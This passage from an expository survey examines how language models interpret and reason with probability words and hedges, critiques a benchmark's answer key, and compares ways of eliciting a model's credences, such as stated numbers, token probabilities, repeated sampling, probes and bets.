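The models' sums are closer to 100 largely because the models give higher numbers. The human sums are all below 100, so somewhat higher numbers for both phrases in a pair will usually bring the sum closer to 100. This doesn't show that the models are more coherent, because only credences in rain and in no rain have to add up to 100%. Someone who uses "likely" for chances of around 70% and "unlikely" for chances of around 15% makes no mistake.

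Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but it sometimes caused strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano once explained that "impossible" meant 90%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 20B, estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt and answered 1% for "almost certain". The study used only one wording for the instructions, so the exact numbers may also depend on that wording.

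### From a number to a word and back

A model could assign sensible numbers to probability words and still choose poor words for a given number. In the round-trip test, Petridis and colleagues gave a model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a phrase describing it. In a separate query, they gave the model its phrase and asked for a number. If the model called 83% "very likely" and then took "very likely" to mean 88%, the error was 5 points. Each model made 150 round trips.

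A model that ignores the question and always answers 50 has an average error of 25 points, so a useful model has to do better than that. But even a perfectly consistent model will make errors if it only ever answers with a few different numbers. Suppose it uses *k* of them. The best it can do is divide the scale into *k* equal parts and always answer with the middle of the right part. Each part is 100/*k* wide, and the average distance from its middle is a quarter of its width, so

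lowest possible average error = 25/*k*.

With five numbers, for example, the average error can't be below 5.

| Model | Different numbers used | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models would have done better by always answering 50. They were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 14B and GPT-5.4 nano, all small models. Mistral 7B's answers showed no reliable relation to the original numbers.

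A low error shows only that a model uses and interprets probability words consistently. A model that called 90% "unlikely" and took "unlikely" to mean 90% would get a perfect score. No people took the test, so it is unclear how good an error of 4.5 is. If "very likely" can describe any credence above some threshold, a listener can't recover 83% from the phrase, so people would make some errors too.

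### Recalling a number or working it out

People may interpret "probably" as 0.7 because they reason that a speaker with a credence of 0.95 would have chosen a stronger phrase. A model could reason the same way, or it could have learned that "probably" and 70% tend to appear together, and the word-to-number tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, looked for this kind of reasoning with sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle philosophers call Moore's paradox. The researchers described twelve situations to twelve models and asked what a speaker in each would say. They separately asked which situations a speaker might be in if she had said the odd sentence. A model that reasoned about speakers would exclude every situation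 in which it had judged that she wouldn't say it.

Most of the models didn't do this. For example, several judged that a speaker who has evidence of rain but believes it is dry would say that it isn't raining, but also that she could say the odd sentence. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they made this kind of mistake in 27% to 58% of the situations where it was possible, depending on the model family. In their written reasoning, they mostly cited a known rule about assertion or looked for another way to read the sentence.

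The study included only unhedged claims, so it bears only indirectly on "probably". If models treat hedges in the same way, the probabilities they give should stay the same when the speaker has no stronger phrase available, whereas a listener who reasons about the speaker should give a higher probability. Varying the phrases available to the speaker would test this directly, but neither Belem and colleagues nor Petridis and colleagues did so.

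### Inferences with "might" and "must"

In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) asked 29 models whether one sentence can be inferred from others. The questions covered "if", "might" and "must". To stop the models from relying on general knowledge, the researchers also wrote versions with invented words, in which a "flugel" was "blimmed" or "zargled". All the models made some basic mistakes, though they made fewer when they reasoned step by step.

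Even the best models gave inconsistent answers. Consider the argument "If Mary was at the wedding, Sue must have been there. Sue might not have been there. So Mary wasn't there." The second sentence means the same as "It's not the case that Sue must have been there", so a consistent reasoner accepts the argument with either wording or with neither. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports that GPT-4 accepted the argument with the "must" wording and rejected it with the "might" wording.

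Philosophers disagree about how to explain such arguments, but the constraint theory rejects both versions. Suppose Ann thinks it equally likely that both women went and that neither did. She is certain that Sue was there if Mary was, and she thinks Sue might not have been there. But her credence that Mary stayed away is only 0.5, so her credences satisfy the premises but not the conclusion.

Choosing between "may" and "has to" is an easier task. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) adapts a test that psychologists use with children. In one story, somebody has hidden a toy in a red, green or blue box. If the model learns that the toy isn't in the red or green box, the right answer is that it "has to" be in the blue one. If the model learns only that the toy isn't in the red box, the right word is "may".

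Li and colleagues gave 150 such stories to eight models, four with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four with 70 or 72 billion. The larger models chose the right word 80% to 95% of the time and the smaller ones 51% to 72%. A model that always answers "has to" gets half the questions right, so they also counted how often a model answered both versions of a story correctly. Qwen2 7B got 51% of the questions right but both versions right only 2% of the time, so it nearly always chose the same word for both. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, got both right 91% of the time.

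All four model families did better when the right answer was "has to" than when it was "may", so their more frequent mistake was to claim too much. This is more worrying than claiming too little. If only the blue box is left, "The toy may be in the blue box" is true, though weaker than it could be. If the green box is still possible, someone who says "The toy has to be in the blue box" is expressing a credence of 1, or close to it, when their credence should be about one half.

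### Inferences with "probably"

Hasan and colleagues built a much larger test around "probably". It has 14,320 prompts, which a program generated from 15 templates by varying the names, the activities and the wording of the question. The templates cover thirteen patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. The table shows six of these patterns, in simplified wording, with the average accuracy of the 29 models.

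| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savir will probably come. | Savir might come. | Yes | 74.3% |
| Savir might come. | Savir will probably come. | No | 44.7% |
| Savir and Ashwin will probably both come. | Savir will probably come. | Yes | 69.5% |
| Savir will probably come. Ashwin will probably come. | They will probably both come. | No | 42.8% |
| Savir will probably come. | Savir will certainly come. | No | 68.3% |
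| If Savir comes, so will Ashwin. Ashwin probably won't come. | Savir probably won't come. | Yes | 54.7% |

Half of the main questions were affirmative, such as "Is it true that Savir might come?" The other half were negative, such as "Is it false that Savir might come?", which reversed the correct answer. The researchers calculated each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was "Yes" and on those whose correct answer was "No", and called the lower of the two its competence floor. A model that answered at random would have a floor of about 0.5, and one that always answered "Yes" would have a floor of 0.

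Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the highest, 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.570. At the other extreme, the smallest Qwen3 model had a floor of 0.095, although it was right on 55% of all questions. It answered "Yes" to nearly everything.

Most of the models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and many were small. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could and set the GPT-OSS models to their lowest reasoning level. The results therefore can't show how well the same models do when they reason at length.

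### Checking the answer key

The scores are only as good as the answers that Hasan and colleagues count as correct. They print a formula for each pattern, and the one for modus tollens (the last row of the table) says that "Probably, if A then B" and "Probably not B" entail "Probably not A". Let A be that Savir comes and B that Ashwin comes, and suppose someone has these credences:

| | Ashwin comes | Ashwin doesn't come |
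|---|---|---|
| Savir comes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Savir doesn't come | 0 | 0.2 |

Introductory logic treats "if A then B" as a material conditional, which is true unless A is true and B is false. Here the conditional's probability is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The probability that Ashwin doesn't come is also 0.6, so both premises hold. But the probability that Savir doesn't come is only 0.2, so the formula fails.

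Under another of the printed formulas, B is at least as likely as A whenever "if A then B" is probable. The same credences are a counterexample, since A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.4.

The problem may lie in the material conditional. Holliday and colleagues point out that almost all specialists reject it as an account of the English word "if", and they criticise earlier tests of language models for using it as the standard. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody flips a fair coin. "If she flips it, it will land heads" then has a probability of 0.9 as a material conditional, although the sensible answer is 0.5. A common alternative is to use the probability of B given A, but both formulas fail on this reading too. With credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 in place of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, B has a probability of about 0.56 given A, and "not B" has a probability of 0.55, but "not A" still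 has only 0.2, and B is still less likely than A.

The example prompts avoid the problem because they state the conditional without "probably", whereas Moss's die example, where the same form of argument failed, had "probably" inside the conditional. Anyone who fully accepts "If Savir comes, so will Ashwin" has a credence of 0 that Savir will come without Ashwin. For them, Savir can't be more likely to come than Ashwin, so both inferences are valid and "Yes" is the correct answer. Someone who is only 95% sure of the conditional could think Savir is up to 5 percentage points more likely to come than Ashwin, but this matters only in borderline cases.

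Hasan and colleagues also define "probably" as a probability of at least 0.5. By this definition, a fair coin will probably land heads and will probably not land heads. Yet they count the inference from "It will probably land heads" to "It's not the case that it will probably not land heads" as valid, and the fair coin is a counterexample. The inference is valid if "probably" means more than 0.5, because the chance of not landing heads must then be below 0.5. None of the example prompts contains a number, so this correction wouldn't change their answers.

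A more serious fault is that, in the negative questions about invalid inferences, Hasan and colleagues treat a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises as if it were false. This affects the questions that begin "Is it false that", "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not probable that". For example, suppose a model is told that Savir will probably come and that Ashwin will probably come, and is then asked "Is it false that they will probably both come?" The answer key marks "Yes" as correct. But if each has a 90% chance of coming and they decide independently, the chance that both come is 81%, so the conclusion is true.

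The question "Does it not follow that Savir might come?" is ambiguous in a different way. In ordinary English, someone who thinks it does follow would often answer "Yes", but the answer key has "No". The models' accuracy on such questions was 29.2%, well below chance. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that "not" is ambiguous in questions, but these answers still count towards the floor.

The results for Gemma 4 31B suggest that the wording of the questions caused many of its errors. It scored 100%, to the nearest percentage point, when asked "Is it valid to conclude…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude…?", but 50% when asked "Does it follow…?" or "Does it not follow…?". A model that understood every inference but read "Does it not follow…?" in the ordinary English way would also score exactly 50%.

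One pair of templates has another problem. Models were less likely to reject the inference from two probable claims to their conjunction when both claims were about the same person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96% of the time for two people at one party, but only 56% of the time for one person doing two things. In the printed example, the person will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation. If the presentation is at the event, he can't give it without attending, so the chance that he does both is the chance that he gives it. The conclusion is then reasonable, even though the inference isn't valid in general.

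These faults matter less for the number of models that beat chance than for how well the best ones did. Hasan and colleagues recalculated the floor without the comparative inference and the one with "not probably not", and 9 models were still above 0.5. With only the three invalid patterns and the four simplest valid ones, the number was 10. It was also 10 with affirmative questions alone, which avoid the faults in the negative ones. The scores themselves changed much more:

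| Model | Floor, all questions | Floor, affirmative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.586 | 0.815 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.455 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.298 | 0.310 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.095 | 0.030 |

The best models reason with "probably" quite well even without time to think, while the weakest accept or reject almost everything.

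### Can a model order the words correctly and still reason badly?

A model can put probability phrases in the right order and still reason poorly with them, because ordering takes only one number for each phrase, and those numbers don't settle which inferences are valid. Suppose a model takes "probably" to mean exactly 0.7, as many people do. If Savir and Ashwin each have a 0.7 chance of coming, the chance that both come is between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on how their plans are related. To reject the inference to "They will probably both come", the model has to consider the case where the chance is 0.4. Validity depends on all the credal states that satisfy the premises, and a single typical number describes at most some of them.

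Some inferences do depend on the order, however. Ranking "might" below "probably" is enough to show that "probably" implies "might" and that the reverse doesn't hold. The models in the benchmark judged the valid inference correctly 74% of the time and the invalid one 45% of the time. The faulty negative questions account for part of the difference, but the small Qwen3 model also accepted 97% of the invalid inferences in affirmative questions, so it clearly wasn't using any ranking it may have learned.

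The contrast between the two kinds of test also comes partly from the choice of models. Petridis and colleagues included more of the large commercial models, and the small models in their study also did badly. Three models appear in both studies. GPT-OSS 20B had a round-trip error of 8.3 and a floor of 0.815 on affirmative questions. The corresponding figures were 9.0 and 0.671 for GPT-5.4 mini, and 27.0 and 0.310 for Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B was the worst of the three both at translating between words and numbers and at inference, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

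## Elicitation studies: how a model's credence is measured

To check whether a model's "probably" matches its confidence, researchers need a number for that confidence. They can ask the model for one, read the probability that its output assigns to an answer, repeat the question and count how often it gives each answer, train a classifier on its internal activity, or offer it bets. Keeling and Street illustrate the first three methods with the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* (he did).

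### Stated numbers

The simplest procedure is to ask the model "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and treat the answer, say 75%, as the elicited credence. This works with any chatbot, and the number is explicitly about the claim. The procedure assumes that the answer depends on some internal state of the model, and not just on what people tend to write after such questions.

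A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then usually picking one at random according to those probabilities. An answer of "75%" is therefore only one of those the model could have given, and Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a credence. But they accept that many reports might be better evidence. If 95% is the most common of 100 reports and nearly all the others fall between 93% and 97%, it is plausible to infer a credence of about 95%. Repetition corrects only for the randomness, however. If the model has learned to write "95%" whatever its internal state, 100 reports are no better evidence of its credence than one.

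### The probability of "Yes"

Researchers with access to the token probabilities can ask "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and look up the probability of "Yes". Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the first word of its answer:

| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "Sure", "Absolutely" and other ways of saying yes | 0.10 |
| "No" and other ways of saying no | 0.10 |
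| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| "Unsure" | 0.03 |
| Irrelevant words, such as "triangle" | 0.05 |

Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such a list into a credence. Taking "Yes" alone gives 0.60, but there is no reason to leave out "Absolutely". Adding the other ways of saying yes gives 0.70, but then the credences in the claim and its negation add up to only 0.80. Dividing 0.70 by 0.80 gives 0.875. This rule sensibly leaves out "triangle", but it also leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the claim just as "Yes" does.

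To include "probably", a researcher has to decide how much confidence it expresses. With 0.7 for "probably" and 0.5 for "unsure", the credence is

(0.70 + 0.12 × 0.7 + 0.03 × 0.5) / 0.95 = 0.84.

Keeling and Street see no obvious justification for combining the two scales in this way, since 0.12 is the probability of producing a word and 0.7 is the confidence expressed by that word. The calculation is also circular in a study of hedges, because researchers must assign a value to "probably" before they can test whether the model uses the word correctly. If "probably" can express any credence above one half, the result could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.88.

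The probabilities also change if the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the meaning is the same. A rule would have to specify which wording counts, or how to combine the probabilities from different wordings.

### Repeated answers

Sampling consistency doesn't require access to token probabilities. The researcher takes a claim from one of the model's answers, asks the same question again *N* times in fresh conversations, and checks whether each new answer contradicts the claim. Then

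sampling consistency = 1 − (number of contradicting answers) / *N*.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers name Fincher, 20 name Quentin Tarantino and 20 say "I don't know". The claim that Fincher directed the film has a sampling consistency of 0.80, because "I don't know" doesn't contradict it. A stricter measure that counted only answers naming Fincher would give 0.60.

Estimates from small samples are very noisy. If a model answers "rain" with a probability of 0.7, about 15% of ten-answer samples will contain at least nine "rain" answers. Nine out of ten, as in the opening weather example, is therefore weak evidence that the underlying rate isn't 70%.

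The result also depends on settings that the user chooses. A model gives each token *k* a score *x*ₖ and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σ exp(*x*ᵢ/*T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens and *T* is a setting called the temperature. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "No" has 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at 2. Another setting, top-*p*, restricts the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*. With *p* at 0.7, "Yes" is the only token left, and the model gives the same answer every time.

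If a model has a credence, changing these settings shouldn't change it. Keeling and Street therefore suggest setting both *T* and *p* to 1, which preserves the probabilities the model learned in training. Even then, they find no positive reason to think that a model with a credence of 0.8 would answer "Yes" 80% of the time.

### Classifiers on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers feed the model sentences they know are true or false, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two kinds apart. The probe then gives a new sentence a score between 0 and 1, which can serve as the elicited credence. A probe doesn't depend on the model's answer, so it could in principle detect a model that represents a claim as false and asserts it anyway.

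The procedure assumes that the probe has found a representation of truth rather than of something correlated with truth in the training sentences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how this assumption can fail. Probes developed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences.

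### Bets and other choices

Economists often elicit credences by paying people for accurate forecasts. Under one scheme, based on the Brier score, someone who reports a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects 79 cents if she reports 0.7, 75 cents if she reports 0.9 and 70 cents if she reports 1, so she expects to earn the most by reporting her actual credence. Researchers can also ask people to choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, to see which they think is more likely.

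Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model can't receive money from a bet, and it is unclear whether it would care if it could. Researchers can still check whether a model's stated probabilities would guarantee a loss for someone who bet on them, known as a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) applies this test to forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models. A Dutch book shows that the probabilities are incoherent, but because the model has nothing at stake, its answers are weaker evidence of its credences than a person's bets are of theirs.

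### Three numbers for one coin

Even a model that knows a probability exactly can give different numbers for it, depending on the prompt. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) discusses a coin biased towards heads. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time and the model has learned this. If the prompt is "The coin landed on", the probability the model gives the word "heads" depends on how often people write it after such phrases, and could be 80%. (Models tend to favour heads even when the prompt says the coin is fair.) If the prompt asks for a prediction, the most accurate policy is to answer "heads" every time, which corresponds to a probability of 100%. If it asks for the chance of heads, the right answer is 60%.

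None of these numbers is a mistake. A model first learns to imitate text, which favours the 0.8. Later training rewards good individual answers and so pushes the probability towards 1. Wagner and Abend argue that token probabilities therefore shouldn't count as estimates of how likely events are. They argue that researchers should have the model state the probability instead, unless they train a separate estimator. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't solve the problem, because there is no clear rule for how much of the probability of "probably heads" should count towards "heads".

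The argument is about the chance of heads, not the model's credence in heads. A model might state the correct 60% because it copied the number from the prompt.

### Shifts with framing and format

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how stated probabilities change when a model receives new information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Each test item had a photograph's caption, a statement about the scene, and an extra sentence that human annotators had marked as making the statement more or less likely. Jhang asked each model for the statement's probability with and without the extra sentence, in separate conversations. The 15 set-ups included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

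In every set-up, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. When Jhang introduced the extra sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", the average movement was 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of the 15 set-ups. This is reasonable, since hearsay is weaker evidence. But discounting hearsay doesn't explain why moves in the wrong direction also became more common in the three main models, rising from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2 7B and from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

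Jhang also varied the form of the answer, asking for one probability in some prompts and for five, each with a weight, in others. Jhang then took the weighted average of the five. In the table, an answer is extreme if it is at most 5% or at least 95%.

| Model | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates | Extreme, one estimate | Extreme, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 points | 10.7 points | 29.6% | 4.3% |
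| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 points | 6.3 points | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 22.8 points | 25.2% | 14.4% |

The two formats give the model the same evidence, so if it has a stable credence, at least one format measures it inaccurately. Jhang can't tell which, because the annotators recorded only the direction each sentence should move the probability, not how far. The format mattered far less for GPT-6.1 Sol than for the two small models, but Jhang ran GPT-6.1 Sol through a coding tool and couldn't control the tool's hidden instructions or sampling settings.

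In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues reported that models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100% and was usually a multiple of 5. Extreme answers are still common in 2026, but those in Jhang's study include very low ones because many of the statements were unlikely to be true. Xiong and colleagues studied models' confidence in their own answers, which is naturally high. Coarse numbers also persist to some extent. In Petridis and colleagues' round-trip test, GPT-5.5 used only 15 different values. A stated 95% may therefore cover a range of internal states that a finer scale would separate.

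### Stability across contexts

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared several procedures by how well they predict whether an answer is correct. Their own method puts an irrelevant sentence in front of the question. For example, before a sum about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace, the model reads that many tourists visited an ancient castle at the weekend. Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and defined

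cross-contextual consistency = 1 − distance between the two distributions of answers,

with the distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives averages for 16 models on three of their six benchmarks. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Procedure | Arithmetic problems | Short factual questions | School statistics |
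|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.532 | 0.490 | 0.496 |
| Repeated answers | 0.861 | 0.792 | 0.577 |
| Answers to paraphrased questions | 0.841 | 0.773 | 0.547 |
| Answers with irrelevant context added | 0.917 | 0.823 | 0.597 |

On the first two benchmarks, repeated answers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well, while stated confidence hardly did. The two procedures must therefore rank many answers differently, at least on average across these models. This is awkward for Wagner and Abend's recommendation to rely on stated probabilities, although they argue from what the numbers mean and not from how accurate current models are.

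A score that predicts errors well is not necessarily a good measure of credence, since a model can be certain and wrong. Cross-contextual consistency isn't meant to be a credence. For example, if a model split its answers evenly between two options both with and without the extra sentence, the distance would be 0 and the consistency would be 1.

### Whether stated probabilities are coherent

If a model's stated probabilities are the credences of a rational agent, they should obey the rules of probability. Earlier models often broke these rules. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models deviated from them systematically, as people do. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) concluded that the models of the time still couldn't give coherent probabilities.

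Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 a task that people had already done, about political events, along with profiles matching those people. They looked for conjunction fallacies, in which someone rates "A and B" as more probable than A or than B. If a person gives rain 0.3 and wind 0.6, giving 0.4 to both happening is a single fallacy, because it exceeds only the figure for rain. Giving 0.7 is a double fallacy, because it exceeds both figures. They also looked for disjunction fallacies, in which someone rates "A or B" as less probable than one of its parts, and checked whether the probabilities given to an event and its negation added up to 1.

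The human participants had made several kinds of error. GPT-5 made only single fallacies, and its probabilities for events and their negations summed to almost exactly 1. This looks like progress since 2024, but the studies used different tasks. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found a similar trend in token probabilities, which larger models update more consistently with the theorem.

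A model's probability judgments can be coherent on one version of a problem and incoherent on another. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked a model called Jev whether it is more probable that a person has a certain job, or that the person has the job and also belongs to an activist group. Jev chose the right answer in all 500 trials of the original problem and the wrong one in all 500 trials of an edited version. The original resembles a famous problem from psychology, so Jev may have learned the answer without learning the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone.

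Jev also returned a probability for each option. In the original version, the right answer got an average of 93.6% when it came first and 86.5% when it came second. Jev chose the right answer every time, so counting its choices would give 100% in either order.

A model can give coherent probabilities that aren't its credences. If it can see its earlier answer of 30%, it can subtract that from 100% to get the probability of the negation. GPT-5 was also given participants' profiles, so it may have been estimating what such a person would think rather than reporting its own confidence.

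### What a literal credence would require

Keeling and Street ask what would make it literally true that a model has a credence of 0.8 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The model would need an internal state that represents this claim with a degree of confidence and helps explain the model's behaviour as human credences help explain ours. A computer could have such a state if a state counts as a credence because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. To know that the credence is 0.8, a researcher would also need an elicitation procedure that tracks the state.

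They reject two ways of making the attribution less demanding. They argue that it can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because the claim is about a film, not which word comes next. They also reject the idea that researchers just want useful numbers, since many researchers hope to train models to be honest about their own internal states. This second argument seems weaker to me, because a researcher can have that hope and still regard today's numbers as proxies, as Gani and colleagues do.

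Keeling and Street review the evidence that models have credences and find none of it conclusive. A model's own reports are weak evidence because it is trained to imitate people. Its ability to navigate and describe a simulated environment might depend on credences or on statistical patterns in language. Probes find information about truth in the activations, but that information could belong to something like a desire that happens to correlate with truth, or to all-or-nothing beliefs. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023) argues, by contrast, that suitably trained models do hold coherent degrees of belief. Its evidence comes from models trained on specially designed artificial texts, so it doesn't settle the question for ordinary chatbots.

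They are sceptical, but they leave open the possibility that repeated answers could track credences with the right settings. They also exclude probes from their assessment of the procedures. Their argument doesn't apply to someone who uses sampling consistency only to predict errors.

### Criteria for belief in a model

Herrmann and Levinstein had already proposed looking for beliefs inside the model, where researchers can inspect and alter every number. An internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria:

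- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It obeys logic and probability, covers combinations of sentences, and stays the same when only the wording changes.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to decide what to write.

A representation inside a model can be both accurate and coherent without being the model's representation of truth. One that tracked "most Westerners believe this" would match "this is true" on most test sentences and would also be fairly coherent. The evidence that models represent truth uniformly across different kinds of statements is discouraging so far. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that truth could correspond to different patterns of activation for positive and negative statements about cities.

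To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and check how the model's answers change. Suppose a model is told that it is raining and asked to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend the newspaper, then it was probably using that representation. Such tests help with Keeling and Street's worry about desires, because a desire would affect the answers differently than a credence would. Reading the activations also means that researchers don't have to decide which words count as "Yes".

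Measuring degrees of confidence remains difficult. Accuracy tests require claims known to be true or false. A well-informed model should have credences near 0 or 1 for these, so passing the tests doesn't show that a probe can distinguish a credence of 0.7 from one of 0.9. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding claims that no model could know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for which a good probe should return about 0.5. But hedges matter most for contested claims and forecasts, where researchers can't check a probe claim by claim.

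### What a comparison with hedges can establish

Comparing hedges with any of these numbers can still answer a definite question if the researcher specifies how the number was obtained. Comparing "probably" with a repetition rate tests whether the word predicts how often the model would give the same answer again. Comparing it with a stated number tests whether the model's words and numbers agree. Comparing it with a probe's output tests whether the word matches an internal representation, to the extent that the probe has identified one. None of these tests requires the number to be a credence. Hedges that match one of these numbers well may not match the others.

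The order of two claims' probabilities is often more reliable than the numbers. For yes-or-no questions, changing the temperature changes the probabilities but never reverses their order. If a model writes "almost certainly" for a claim at 0.6 and "probably" for one at 0.9, its words are in the wrong order at any temperature. When questions have many possible answers, the order can reverse. Suppose one question has two answers at 0.5 each, and another has one answer at 0.45 and 55 others at 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.45 rises to 0.97, while the two answers at 0.5 stay the same.

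Some mismatches also appear whichever procedure the researcher uses. If a model writes "It will rain" without a hedge, states a probability of 50% when asked, and contradicts that claim in half of its repeated answers, the unhedged claim is too strong by either measure. But agreement between the two measures is only partly independent confirmation, because both depend on the same token probabilities and sampling settings, and one badly chosen setting can distort both.

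## Studies of model answers: whether hedges track confidence

Researchers test a model's own hedges by having it answer questions and comparing the wording of each claim with how consistently the model repeats that claim. Yona and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and most later studies use some version of it.

### Scoring an answer

The researcher gives the answer to a second language model, the judge. The judge lists the claims in the answer and gives each one a decisiveness between 0 and 1. Yona and colleagues told their judge to rely only on the wording and included a few scored examples. A claim that began with "I think" got 0.8, and an answer that named two possible episodes of a television series got 0.5 for each. The judge also checks each claim against repeated answers, usually 20, to measure the claim's sampling consistency. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between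 decisiveness and consistency.

Suppose a model writes about *Fight Club*: "David Fincher directed it. It probably came out in 1999. The story takes place in Chicago."

| Claim | Decisiveness | Contradicting answers out of 20 | Sampling consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fincher directed it | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| It came out in 1999 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| It takes place in Chicago | 1 | 11 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

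The average gap is 0.90 / 3 = 0.30, so the answer's faithfulness is 0.70. The model hedged the one claim it always repeats and stated without a hedge a claim it usually contradicts. Comparing averages would have hidden most of this, because average decisiveness (0.9) and average consistency (0.8) differ by only 0.1. But on the constraint view, the hedge on the release date isn't a fault, and the answer should score 0.80.

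The score for Chicago also depends on how the researcher treats answers that don't mention the setting. Yona and colleagues count contradictions, so an answer that leaves out the setting counts as agreement. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues check whether each new answer supports the claim. If the other nine answers don't mention the setting, the consistency is 0.45 under Yona's rule but at most 0.23 under Liu's. Yona and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using questions whose answers contain a single claim.

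### How reliable the judges are

Yona and colleagues checked their judge by inserting known hedges into 100 answers and comparing its scores with the University of Illinois survey of probability words. The scores broadly matched the survey. Liu and colleagues later did a similar check with 300 answers and several judges. Scores from their best combination of judge and instructions had a correlation of 0.67 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 set-up. Gani and colleagues reached 0.88 on short texts with a newer judge.

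The low figure for the 2024 set-up casts doubt on its finer distinctions between hedges. It matters less for answers with no hedge, which any competent judge should score near 1.

A judge could also make hedges look more faithful than they are. Belem and colleagues found that models assign a higher number to the same phrase when they believe the claim it qualifies. If a judge does this too, it will give true claims higher decisiveness scores. Models also tend to repeat true claims more consistently, so the judge's bias could create a correlation between wording and consistency that isn't in the answers. Telling the judge to consider only the wording may not prevent this.

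### Averaging over confidence levels

Average faithfulness depends heavily on how hard the questions are. For a model that never hedges, an answer's faithfulness equals its consistency. Such a model scores 0.9 on easy questions where its average consistency is 0.9, and 0.5 on hard questions where it is 0.5, although it writes the same way for both.

Yona and colleagues therefore use a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten groups by consistency, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, average the faithfulness within each group, and then average the ten results. Each confidence level has the same weight, however many answers fall into it. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest group, 0.95 in the highest, and 0.5 overall.

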